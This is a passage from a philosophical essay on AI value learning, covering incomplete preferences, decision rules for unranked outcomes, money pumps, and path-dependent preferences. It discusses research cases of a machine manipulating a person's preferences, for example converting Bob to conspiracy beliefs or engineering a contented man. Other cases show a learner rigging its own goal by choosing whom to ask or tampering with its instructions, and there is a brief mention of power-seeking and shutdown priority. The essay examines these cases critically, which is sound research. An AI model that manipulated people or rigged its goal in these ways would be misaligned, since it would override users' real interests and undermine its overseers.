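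The four-outcome example cannot settle this dispute, because scores on any one valuation automatically satisfy the assumption. The case for keeping the assumption is that "equally good" ought to mean that one thing can replace the other. If A+ were exactly as good as B, and B exactly as good as A, it is hard to see how A+ could be better than A.

### Vagueness, incomparability and parity

People who accept that A and B are neither better, worse nor equal still disagree about why.

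One explanation is that "better" is vague. A may be a borderline case of being better than B, just as some men are borderline cases of baldness. Raleigh cites John Broome's discussion of this view. The view fits well with admissible valuations, because each valuation is one way to make "better" precise. On every valuation, A is better than B, worse than B or equal to B, so someone who holds this view can say that one of the three must be true but that nothing determines which.

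Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz, have argued that some options are incomparable. If A and B are incomparable, no comparison between them is true, even vaguely. The three valuations would then be misleading, because each implies a comparison between A and B.

In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang (2022) argues that two options might be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. They might instead be "on a par". Her example is the sharp thrill of a bungee jump and the languid pleasure of a hot bath. These pleasures differ in quality, and she finds it implausible that one is worth exactly 1.246 times the other. Yet both may be in the same "neighborhood" of value, so it would be odd to say that nobody can compare them.

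To question whether better, worse and equal are the only ways two things can compare, Chang imagines a community that recognises only better and worse and calls everything else incomparable. If a visitor told one of its members that his talk was exactly as interesting as hers, he wouldn't know whether to feel flattered, because he has overlooked equality. Chang thinks most of us have overlooked parity in the same way. The story is a good reason not to define "comparable" as "better, worse or equal", but it doesn't show that parity exists, since someone who blames vagueness can describe the bath and the jump just as well.

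These views give a machine different reasons to consult the woman. If Regan is right, she may not know which future is better, and the machine should look for more evidence. If "better" is vague, the machine can ask her to make her preferences more precise and accept whatever she decides. Chang believes that rational people can create reasons for themselves as well as discover them. A machine that chose between two futures on a par without consulting the woman would leave her no chance to create her own reasons for choosing one.

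Parity also distinguishes cases that the formal test treats alike. A is unranked against both B and D, but only A and B seem close in value. D is 5 points better than A on the pleasure valuation and at least 50 points worse on each of the others.

### Two unranked outcomes can both be great

The woman can't tell whether to welcome A or B just from knowing that they are unranked, since two dreadful futures can also be unranked. As Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou offers a way to say more by distinguishing appraisals that compare options with each other from appraisals that place an option in a category, such as poor, good or great.

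Suppose that on each valuation an outcome is poor below 20, okay from 20, good from 45 and great from 60. A and B are great on every valuation, so the woman can call both definitely great without deciding which is better. Today is okay on every valuation, while D is great on the pleasure valuation and poor on the other two. Armstrong's adequate outcomes form the same kind of category, with a lower threshold.

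Rankings alone do not provide these categories. Someone has to decide where "great" begins, and the exact point will be somewhat arbitrary. If "great" began at 65, neither A nor B would be great on every valuation. But a person can be unsure whether a score of 60 is great and still be sure that 5 isn't.

Andreou uses categories to explain what goes wrong in a puzzle by Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that causes pain, and he gets more money each time he turns it up one setting. The extra pain is so slight that he always prefers the higher of two neighbouring settings. After a thousand steps he is rich and in agony, and he would rather be back at the start with nothing. No single step takes him from a clearly good situation to one that is merely okay, because the boundary between them is vague. Andreou argues that the man should judge the whole series of choices and not end up in a worse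 category than he could have reached.

Thoma replies that he could avoid agony using only his preferences, if he applies them to the whole series. He could follow a rule excluding any option that is "covered". Option A is covered if he prefers some option B to A, and also prefers B to every option that he likes less than A. A setting with a lot of money and little pain would usually cover the last setting, so he should never end up there.

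Thoma discusses cyclic preferences, and the rule is less useful when preferences have gaps. In the four-outcome example, the rule excludes today, which A covers, but it doesn't exclude D, because no outcome is definitely better than D. If the woman insists on an outcome that is great on every valuation, she can reject D. Thoma also argues that preferences can misrepresent what people care about, such as having less pain or more money, and that the same problem seems to undermine Andreou's use of categories. So a machine would do better to learn why the woman calls a future great than to record only that she does.

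### Why not fill in the gaps for her?

A designer could avoid these complications by choosing one valuation and treating it as the woman's own. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) criticises welfare economists for doing something similar. Suppose a man chooses a small flat near his office one day and a large one near the woods the next. Economists who use preference purification treat this inconsistency as a mistake, construct the consistent preferences he would have if he were rational, and use those to measure what is good for him.

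Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rational people must have complete and consistent preferences. It doesn't follow that one particular set already represents the man's interests. He may be obliged to settle on some exchange rate between space and commuting time, but neither the theory nor anything in his mind determines which one. Until he settles on a rate, it may be indeterminate which flat is better for him. It may remain indeterminate afterwards if he picks the rate arbitrarily and his underlying desires stay as vague as before.

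The same can happen with risk. In a puzzle by Maurice Allais, which Thoma adjusts for inflation, someone will draw one of 100 tickets. People can take €250 million whichever ticket comes up, or a gamble in which 89 tickets pay the same amount, ten pay €1.25 billion and one pays nothing. Many choose the certain sum. In a second draw, they can have either ten tickets that pay €1.25 billion or eleven that pay €250 million, and the rest pay nothing. Many choose the larger prize. If money is all they care about, making both choices is inconsistent according to expected utility theory. The two decisions differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay, and within each decision those tickets pay the same whichever option people choose. A person could become consistent by being more cautious in the second choice or bolder in the first. Thoma suspects that often no fact about the person's psychology determines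 which change would be truer to them.

Vague preferences affect how we judge futures as well as lotteries. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how good a future is by asking which gambles that risk extinction would be equally good. A person with no settled attitude to risk may have no precise answer.

Thoma gives two reasons why imposing precision does harm. The first is that it can lead to overcorrection. If the man loses nothing by switching between flats, he isn't acting against his own interests, but an economist with an overly precise measure might still interfere with his choices. The second is that the analyst's own values can influence the measure unnoticed. Advocates of nudging, for example, tend to assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier snack, and some methods for correcting choices under risk impose neutrality towards risk. Health may be worth promoting, but the economist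 can no longer claim to be only helping people get what they want.

A value learner could do this on a far larger scale. An arbitrary default might not matter much to one person, but if the same default filled the gaps in a billion people's preferences, it would move all of them in the direction its designer favoured.

Thoma suggests either using a method that leaves some options unranked or bringing in other values openly and under democratic control. An example of the first is Bernheim and Rangel's (2009) framework, which ignores choices that are clearly mistakes and ranks two options only when people choose consistently between them. It can still support definite advice, for instance about default pension plans.

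### When firm convictions conflict

The woman's preferences have gaps because she has never settled some questions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches a similar result from convictions people hold firmly. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showing that no complete ranking of populations can jointly satisfy several principles that most people find compelling.

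One of these theorems involves four populations. The numbers here are an illustration.

1. A million people have a wellbeing of 100.
2. The same million have 101, and there are 999 million more people with 1.
3. A billion people all have 2.
4. A billion people all have 3.

Population 2 seems no worse than 1, because everyone from population 1 is better off in 2 and the added lives are worth living. Population 3 seems at least as good as 2, because it is perfectly equal and has a higher total. Population 4 is clearly better than 3, because everyone is better off. So population 4 must be better than 1. But many people are convinced that a million wonderful lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which would make 1 at least as good as 4 and contradict that conclusion.

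Eckersley argues that learning values from people doesn't remove this problem, because people's answers will reflect the same conflicting principles. He also doesn't think a designer should just drop one of the principles, because people are uncertain and divided about which to drop. He recommends that machines making high-stakes decisions have uncertain objectives.

One version leaves some outcomes unranked, and Eckersley proves that it must leave open at least two of the comparisons in the circle. If only the comparison between populations 1 and 4 were open, the other three would still imply that 4 is better. Admissible valuations can produce the required gaps if one violates the principle about wonderful lives and another violates the principle about adding people, since the two then differ on two comparisons and match on the rest.

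The other version gives each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking must break at least one link in the circle, so the chances of breaking each link must add up to at least 100%. In a circle of n links, at least one principle must therefore have a 1/n or greater chance of being violated, which is at least 25% for four links.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to take power away from people. He notes that human totalitarianism has often rested on moral certainty. He doesn't prove the conjecture. But if controlling more resources would let a machine do better on the pleasure, achievement and friendship valuations alike, uncertainty between them gives it no reason to hold back. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) addresses part of this danger more directly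 by proposing that an instruction to shut down should have absolute priority over a machine's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could outweigh it.

### Choosing among unranked outcomes

A machine may have to act even when no outcome is definitely best. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equal, or do research to rank them. He considers none of these ideal.

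The most permissive rule is to pick any undominated outcome, meaning one that no available alternative is definitely better than. In the example, this rules out today and permits A, B and D. The rule never permits an outcome that is worse than an available alternative on every valuation, but it could give the woman the happiness machines.

A more cautious rule, maximin, chooses the outcome whose lowest score on any valuation is highest. The lowest scores are 30 for today, 60 for A, 60 for B and 5 for D, so A and B tie. The coffee in A+ raises the lowest score to 61, so maximin would choose A+ over B even though the two are unranked. Maximin treats A and B as exactly equal, contrary to the small-improvement argument.

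To apply minimax regret, we calculate how far each outcome falls short of the best available score on each valuation, then choose the outcome whose largest shortfall is smallest. The best available scores are 95, 90 and 70.

| Outcome | Pleasure shortfall | Achievement shortfall | Friendship shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 55 | 55 | 40 | 55 |
| A | 5 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
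| B | 35 | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| D | 0 | 80 | 65 | 80 |

This rule selects A. But if D were unavailable, the best pleasure score would be 90, B's largest shortfall would fall to 30, and A and B would tie. So the choice between A and B depends on whether D, the future with the happiness machines, is available, although the rule would never choose it. If someone replaced D with an equally lopsided future that scored 10, 100 and 5, the rule would select B. Anyone who controls the list of options could use this to steer the machine's choice.

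Both rules also require the three scales to be comparable. The woman's preferences may not settle how to compare them, which was also a problem for Armstrong's mixture of preferences and pleasure. Rescaling just the pleasure valuation changes what both rules select.

| Pleasure scores | Any undominated outcome | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | A, B or D | A and B tie | A |
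| Halved | A, B or D | A | B |
| Doubled | A, B or D | B | A |

Halving the pleasure scores gives them more influence under maximin and less under minimax regret. Maximin selects A, which does better on pleasure, because the halved scores are low. Minimax regret selects B because the differences in pleasure are now small. Averaging the scores has the same weakness of depending on how they are scaled, and on the original scales it would even rank D slightly above today, at 36.7 against 35.

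Whether one outcome is definitely better than another does not depend on how the scales compare. Whether an outcome is definitely great, meaning great on every valuation, does not depend on this either, as long as the boundaries for "great" move with the scales. A machine that chose any definitely great outcome would select A or B in all three rows of the table. That makes this rule the most attractive one for this example, although it gives no guidance when no available outcome is great on every valuation.

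Gambles create a further problem. Suppose a machine can either toss a coin to choose between A and B or pick a safe future that scores 70, 70 and 66. The coin toss has average scores of 75, 75 and 67.5, so it is definitely better than the safe future if we judge gambles by their averages. Yet the woman will end up with either A or B, and neither is definitely better than the safe future.

This violates a principle that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* calls Negative Dominance: a gamble can be preferable only if at least one of its possible results is preferable to a possible result of the alternative. The paper proves that sufficiently rich incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this principle and Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory which says that if one option is better than another, mixing each with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't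 change that. The paper recommends exploring theories that give up Independence. The method of admissible valuations doesn't yet resolve this conflict, which matters because almost any action by a powerful machine is a gamble.

### The money pump

Some decision theorists argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because other people can exploit them. Suppose the machine has A+ and a trader offers to swap it for B. The two are unranked, so the machine may agree. The trader then offers A for B, and the machine may agree again. It now has A, which is definitely worse than the A+ it gave up. This is called a money pump because the trader could charge the machine for the swaps.

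Thornley replies that the machine's preferences never force it to accept both trades. It can protect itself by remembering what it has turned down and refusing anything definitely worse. Once it has given up A+, it will keep B when the trader offers A. It had no preference for A over B, so it loses nothing by refusing.

He also argues that this policy never makes a machine act against its preferences. He assumes that "definitely better" is transitive, and that the machine knows which trades are coming and can predict its own choices. Suppose the machine gives up option A to choose later between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was not definitely worse than A. Now suppose the policy ruled out B because it was definitely worse than A, and the machine definitely preferred B to C. Then C would also be definitely worse than A, so the machine would not have given up A.

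A critic can object that A+ is no longer available when the machine has to choose between A and B. If only the remaining options matter, the earlier availability of A+ gives the machine no reason to rule out A. Whether the objection is right depends on whether it is reasonable to judge choices one at a time or as parts of a plan, and Andreou and many decision theorists disagree about that. For a machine, this is partly a design question, because engineers could build one that follows Thornley's policy whether or not perfectly rational agents would.

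Even if the money-pump argument succeeded, it would show only that the machine should have complete preferences, not which ones. There may be several permissible ways to complete its preferences, as Thoma points out about people. A machine that adopted only the pleasure valuation would be immune to this money pump and would choose the happiness machines.

A drawback of Thornley's policy is that whether people get A or B depends on which offers came before, even though the machine's preferences are the same. A machine that has given up A+ will choose B over A. If it had instead given up a slightly improved B, it would choose A.

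## Judging outcomes when preferences depend on the path taken

Unlike the trading machine's preferences, people's preferences change, and a powerful machine could change them on purpose. If a machine shapes both a future and the people who live in it, their approval may be poor evidence that the future is good.

People tend to approve of whatever they end up with, even when nobody is manipulating them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. This happened most often when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. A woman who could barely decide between two cities may sincerely say ten years later that she picked the right one, and she might well have said the same about the other if she had chosen it.

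### Three lives

Suppose Daniel, who is nineteen, works in his uncle's bicycle shop and likes it. A machine could leave him there or steer him towards becoming a musician, a monk, or a man engineered by the machine to be content with only a small warm room and the same soup every day. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for each life, as judged by Daniel now and by the three men he could become.

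| Life | Daniel now | The musician | The monk | The contented man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle shop | 60 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Music | 50 | 85 | 30 | 30 |
| Monastery | 35 | 45 | 80 | 50 |
| Small room | 5 | 10 | 15 | 99 |

If the machine's goal is to satisfy the preferences Daniel ends up with, it scores each life by the preferences he would have after living it. The bicycle shop gets 60, music 85, the monastery 80 and the small room 99, so the machine puts him in the small room. Better technology makes this problem worse, because it lets the machine turn him into someone even easier to please.

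If the goal is to satisfy the preferences Daniel has now, he stays in the bicycle shop. He hasn't yet learned to love music or prayer, and the machine has no reason to let him learn. If a machine had followed this rule when he was six, it would have kept giving him the plastic dinosaurs he wanted then.

His present preferences may also not cover much of his future. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, points out that a new technology can give people values that don't replace any they had before. His example is a teenager in the 1990s who discovers the internet and comes to care about open access. A few years earlier, the boy's values would have included no view about it.

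One compromise is to require a life that several of Daniel's possible selves would each score at least 45. If his present self and the musician count, only music passes. If the musician and the monk count, only the monastery passes. If all four selves count, no life passes, including the one he already has.

The musician and the monk disagree about how to live, but either would plausibly have a very good life. Daniel needs a principle that permits both lives and rules out the small room, but he doesn't seem to need a unique target.

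### Past and future selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asks whether desires that a person no longer has still count. He imagines that when he was young he wanted most of all to be a poet, and that this desire wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it. Now he has lost interest. Few people would say he should write poems for the sake of the young man he used to be. But anyone who thinks we should give equal weight to our past, present and future desires has trouble explaining why he shouldn't.

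Another of Parfit's examples supports the opposite conclusion. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit a large estate. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and he makes his wife promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to. She may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it. A machine that always deferred to the later self would revoke the document.

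Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes choosing by a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. Suppose each life gets one score from Daniel now and another from the man he would become. With equal weights, music has the highest average at 67.5, followed by the bicycle shop at 60, the monastery at 57.5 and the small room at 52. Other weights can change the choice. If his present self gets more than about 71% of the weight, Daniel stays in the shop. If it gets less than about 24%, he goes to the small room.

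Pettigrew doesn't think one set of weights is right for everyone, so his method leaves some of the choice open. It also requires the different selves' ratings to be on the same scale, and it doesn't remove the incentive to engineer people. If a machine could create a man who rated his small room at 500, the room would score highest even with equal weights.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. If entering a monastery is like this, Daniel's score of 35 is a guess about a life he can't yet imagine living. Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences partly to discover who they will become. That gives Daniel a reason to try the monastery, but the same reason applies to the engineered life.

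### Learning to want less

The contented man resembles the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. Elster mainly objects to how these preferences form. The fox doesn't notice his preference changing, whereas someone who deliberately trains himself to want less knows what he is doing.

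In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a part of India without reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they seemed to feel no anger about their situation. Nussbaum concludes that we can't judge how well people are doing just by asking whether they are satisfied. She proposes a list of capabilities that everyone should have, including health, education and political participation.

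By this standard the contented man is badly off, but the monk may seem badly off too, since he has given up property, sex and much of his freedom. Nussbaum can reply that what matters is what people are able to do. Someone who is fasting could eat, unlike someone who is starving, and the monk could leave the monastery. But the machine might leave the door of the small room unlocked, so that the contented man could walk out if he wanted to. Whether he is really able to leave depends on whether a person counts as able to do something his brain no longer lets him want to do.

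Adapting to circumstances isn't always a misfortune. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. If a man loses his sight and comes to love the piano, he has adapted to what he can do, but we shouldn't treat his love of the piano as a sign that something is wrong with him.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Computer scientists have run into the same problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) modifies the standard mathematical model of a machine that acts step by step to maximise one fixed reward function. In the modified model, the person has a cognitive state θ at each step, which includes his preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how he judges things. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can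 change θ as well as the world.

Any of these reward functions can score any step, so the musician's function can score a day in the monastery, for example. The designer must therefore decide which function counts for which day. Making θ part of the situation and writing a single reward function doesn't avoid this decision, because the designer still has to say how that function scores a day on which the person changes.

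In one of their examples, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Ordinary Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the machine stops, he goes back to normal.

In another example, which they adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, even though he would hate it if he became one. He won't start without encouragement. The table shows what a machine would do for each man under eight notions of alignment, assuming Bob starts out as his ordinary self and the machine plans at least three steps ahead.

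| Notion | Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Show him theories | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Show him theories | Push him to write until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him to write |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him to write |
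| Natural shifts | The person he would have become without the machine | Leave him alone | Push him to write |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, provided the machine hasn't changed how he develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Privileged | One self, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

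Real-time scoring can lead the machine to convert Bob, even though each moment gets its score from the person living through it. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states and a permanent change between them. If the changed person can average a higher reward in the long run than the unchanged one ever could, a machine that plans far enough ahead will change him. Final scoring is worse because it ignores Bob's objections at the start. The machine converts him even when there is only a single step, because converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10.

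Initial scoring protects ordinary Bob. But if the machine first encounters him after his conversion, it will keep him converted, and will convert him again if he recovers. Initial scoring also pushes Derek into a life that he will score at −10 at every step. Myopic scoring prevents long campaigns of persuasion, but it rewards clickbait, which pleases users now and leaves them disillusioned later.

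Two of the notions are meant to respect how a person would have developed without the machine. Under natural-shifts scoring, the machine still pushes Derek, since he would have kept his ambition if left alone. The constrained version forbids any change to how the person's preferences develop, which would rule out a good teacher's influence as well as a manipulator's. Neither notion allows for the machine helping anyone become wiser than he would have been without it.

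Privileging one reward function avoids these problems if the designer chooses it well. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as an example of this approach. But the designer needs a reason for the choice, and satisfying the chosen self's preferences can still create a person who rejects them, as happens to Derek.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal. It applies the test for "definitely better" to a person's possible selves. The machine may act only if every self rates the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one for which no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

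This test would keep Daniel in the bicycle shop, because he scores every other life lower. It also gives a veto to every self the machine could bring about, including the conspiracy theorist and the contented man, so the more ways a machine has of changing people, the less it is allowed to do for them.

ParetoUD handles Bob's and Derek's cases well, but Carroll and colleagues add a third. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired, scrolling through bad news. Her AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores this at −100, and the energetic woman she would become scores it at 100, the same scores as in Bob's case. Any rule that uses only these scores must therefore either let the AI convert Bob or stop it from nudging Diana.

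That result is strong because it doesn't depend on which of the eight notions anyone prefers. To tell the two cases apart, the machine needs to know more, such as whether Diana hired the trainer to push her on days like this. Carroll and colleagues say their model would need to let people express preferences about how they change. This would help with Diana, although a machine that can change what people want can probably change those preferences too.

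The scores are invented. A defender of real-time scoring could say that converting Bob is right if his new life is really worth 100 a day to him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can compare the scores of different selves and add them up over time, both of which philosophers dispute. They also see rough versions of these rules in existing products. Recommender systems that maximise clicks resemble real-time scoring. Chatbots trained on ratings of finished answers resemble final scoring, which creates an incentive to flatter the rater.

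They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and children who are changing without having a theory of how to do it.

### The child who picks which parent to ask

A value learner can also go wrong without changing anyone's values, by controlling which evidence it collects. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that learn a goal and pursue it at the same time. In its smallest example, a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor will ask one parent and adopt whatever goal that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child will get a reward of 10 with the banker's goal and 1 with the doctor's.

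Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child then learns nothing by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the learner can push the expected result towards an easier goal.

Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever goal the child ends up with. By the banker's standard, asking the mother is worth 9 and asking the father 10. By the doctor's standard, they are worth 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by both standards. The child still asks the mother, because she makes banking the goal and the choice then scores 9, while asking the father makes medicine the goal and scores only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of loss under some reassignment of the rewards.

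A riggable learner may also avoid asking what its goal should be. In one simulation, both parents would answer "doctor" if asked. Until the learner asks, it gives half weight to each goal, so it avoids both parents and goes straight for the banker's money. It earns 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 under the doctor goal, where it could have earned 0.9.

Asking is harmless if the parents are certain to agree, because either answer tells the child the same fact about the world. Learning of this kind is uninfluenceable. If R is a possible goal, h is everything the learner has done and seen, and μ is a possible state of the world, then

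P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

with the sum running over all the possible worlds. The state of the world settles the goal, and the learner's actions can only help it find out which world it is in.

A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the learner can't shift the goal on average, which still allows odd behaviour. Suppose a chess program will play white or black depending on a coin toss, with the goal of winning. Before the toss, it can change its goal to having its opponent win, and it does so because losing at chess is easy. The process is still unriggable, because the chance that its goal ends up being a win for white is one half either way.

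Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell a machine to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The machine can then write the goal itself. If we instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written if we had never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this method requires designers to decide a great deal in advance, and that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

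When values are path-dependent, the choice of default can also be arbitrary. In the simulations, the designers made the mother's answer correct by choosing a default in which the learner asks her. If the father's answer had an equal claim, they could have chosen him instead. Daniel could become a musician or a monk, depending on whom he meets next year. A machine could aim at whatever he would have wanted if nobody had built it, which it couldn't manipulate. But this gives one of his possible lives authority over the others only because the machine is absent from it. The method stops the machine from making the arbitrary choice in its own favour, but it doesn't remove the need for one.

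### Limits on influence

Experiments give some evidence of how strongly machines already influence people. Kanwal and Tran cite one on about 689,000 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher wellbeing. These changes are much smaller than acquiring a new set of values, but a machine that talks to someone every day for years would have far more opportunity to influence them.

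Kanwal and Tran think such influence is unavoidable and that designers should aim to govern it. They want a machine to promote people's wellbeing within five constraints:

- It should not create lasting conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
- The person should endorse the path when looking back from the end of it.
- The machine should not change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with some baseline.
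- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The contented man easily passes several of these tests, because he has no inner conflict, endorses everything that has happened to him, and needn't believe anything false. Keeping Daniel out of the small room therefore depends almost entirely on the limits on the amount of change and on closing off options. But a limit on the amount of change might also keep him out of the monastery.

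That limit also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the machine with minimal intervention in some settings, or with a human tutor in education. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone already heading towards addiction or violence. Their formula also has a technical weakness, because it compares a person's expected preferences under the machine with her expected preferences under the baseline. If the machine were equally likely to make her much more religious or much less religious, the two possibilities could cancel out, and the formula would show no influence.

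They don't claim their constraints are the only correct ones. Their proposal is useful mainly because it makes designers state how much change they would allow and what they would measure that change against.

### Whether reflection converges

These difficulties would matter less if reflection led everyone to the same values. If Daniel would end up with the same values after a thousand years of careful thought, whether he began as a musician or a monk, a machine could aim at those values and ignore how he reached them.

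This hope has some basis, since the order in which people learn facts often doesn't matter. Two ideal reasoners who start with the same beliefs and see the same evidence, in whatever order, will end up with the same beliefs. But a moral argument can change the standards by which someone judges the next one.

Suppose a woman's view on some question is a number from 0 to 100, and each speech she hears moves her halfway towards the speaker's position. She starts at 50. If she hears a speaker at 0 and then one at 100, she ends at 62.5. In the opposite order, she ends at 37.5. If the two speakers take turns forever, her starting point gradually stops mattering, but her view keeps swinging between about 33 and 67, always nearer to whoever spoke last. Real people don't follow such a simple formula, but the example shows that hearing every argument doesn't guarantee a single answer.

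Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the idea that what is valuable for a person is what an idealised version of her would want. He doubts that any one way of idealising someone is privileged. One version of her might read everything ever written, another might live a hundred different lives, and the two might give her different advice. She could ask which process she would trust on reflection, but she would first have to choose a way of reflecting. Carlsmith thinks she may at some point have to decide what to value instead of waiting to discover it.

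Even if people's preferences did converge on reflection, that wouldn't show that the result was good. Suppose people who can redesign their own minds have a 1% chance each year of slipping into a state of contentment that nobody wants to leave. After 500 years, more than 99% of them would be in it. They would agree because the state is hard to leave, whether or not it is good.

Some evidence suggests that people expect their moral views to resist reflection. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed about 1,000 American workers for *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*. The respondents disagreed strongly about questions such as whether abortion is immoral. Many said they wouldn't change their view even if they changed their mind about a seemingly relevant question, such as whether the fetus is conscious. People may be wrong about how they would respond, and answering a survey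 isn't the same as reflecting for years.

The respondents were more open to shared procedures, and generally liked the idea of society settling policy through some form of reflection, such as democracy. Their support weakened when the survey said the people deciding would hold moral or political beliefs opposite to the respondents' own. A follow-up survey in 2023, which *Aligned with who* summarises, asked which values people would want in AI systems smarter than humans. The researchers concluded that people may be open to AI that follows a procedure for finding better values. So people might accept the result of a reflective process without expecting to agree with it, but probably not if they think their opponents control the process.

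### Conditions on a good path

If we can't judge a life by where it ends, we might judge it by how the person got there. Forbidding the machine to deceive anyone is a natural first condition, but an honest machine could still influence Daniel by choosing which truths to tell him. It could introduce him to every bitter, unemployed musician in the country and every former monk who regrets his vows. It could then describe the small room accurately and mention that nobody who lives there has ever complained.

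Another possible condition is that the change must be reversible. The machine could meet this condition by giving the contented man a button that restores his old self at any time, but he would never press it, because he doesn't want to be anyone else. The condition also excludes too much. A child who learns to read can't easily unlearn it, and hardly anyone thinks this counts against teaching her.

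Requiring the person's approval at each step instead can allow a bad outcome and block a good one. Suppose the machine offers every month to make Daniel slightly easier to please. He always accepts, since the change is tiny and pleasant, and twenty years later he is in the small room. The same requirement would stop a clinic from helping an alcoholic who begs the staff to let him leave on his third day without a drink, although he asked them beforehand to ignore him and will thank them afterwards.

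Combining the conditions doesn't solve the problem. The machine could answer all of Daniel's questions truthfully, provide the button, ask his permission every month, and still lead him to the small room. Requiring the nineteen-year-old to approve the whole route in advance would prevent that. But it would also keep him out of the monastery, which he scores at 35, even though the monk may judge that life at least as well as he does.

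The views of the other selves may be a better guide. Everyone except the man in the small room scores his life at 15 or below. The musician and the monk wouldn't want to swap places, but each can see some value in the other's life. There is good reason to be suspicious of a life that appeals only to the person the machine has designed to enjoy it. That doesn't prove the life is bad, because most Europeans in 1600 would have scored an atheist's life just as low.

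## How much is lost when the chosen values are not one's own

The musician scores his own life at 85 and the monk's at 45, so by his standards he would lose nearly half if a machine made him a monk. The loss could be much smaller or much larger when a machine divides the resources of a whole world. Armstrong expects the loss to be tolerable even for a value that gets only 5% of the weight. Whether he is right depends mainly on how quickly the returns to resources diminish.

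### Dividing a planet

Suppose a machine has to divide a new planet between wilderness and cities, and land used for one does nothing for the other. The machine gives wilderness 5% of the weight and cities 95%. If x is the share of the land left wild and f(x) is the value which that share produces, the machine maximises

0.05 × f(x) + 0.95 × f(1 − x)

A woman who cares only about wilderness wants to know how f(x) compares with f(1), the value of a planet that is entirely wild.

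With linear returns, f(x) = x and every hectare is worth as much as the one before. Another hectare of city always adds 19 times as much to the machine's total as another hectare of wilderness, so the machine builds on all the land and the woman gets 0.

With square-root returns, f(x) = √x, and it takes four times as much land to produce twice the value. The first wild hectares are now worth a great deal, so the machine leaves some land alone. It stops when one more hectare would add the same amount on either side:

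0.05 ÷ (2√x) = 0.95 ÷ (2√(1 − x))

This gives √(1 − x) = 19√x, so 1 − x = 361x and x = 1/362. The woman gets √(1/362), or about 5% of her maximum.

Returns can diminish much faster than that. If f(x) = log(1 + 1,000,000x), the first millionth of the planet already provides 5% of the maximum, and later each tenfold increase in land adds about 17 points. The two sides balance when

0.05 ÷ (1 + 1,000,000x) = 0.95 ÷ (1 + 1,000,000(1 − x))

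The solution is an x just under 0.05. The woman gets log(50,000) ÷ log(1,000,001), or about 78% of her maximum, and people who care only about cities get more than 99% of theirs.

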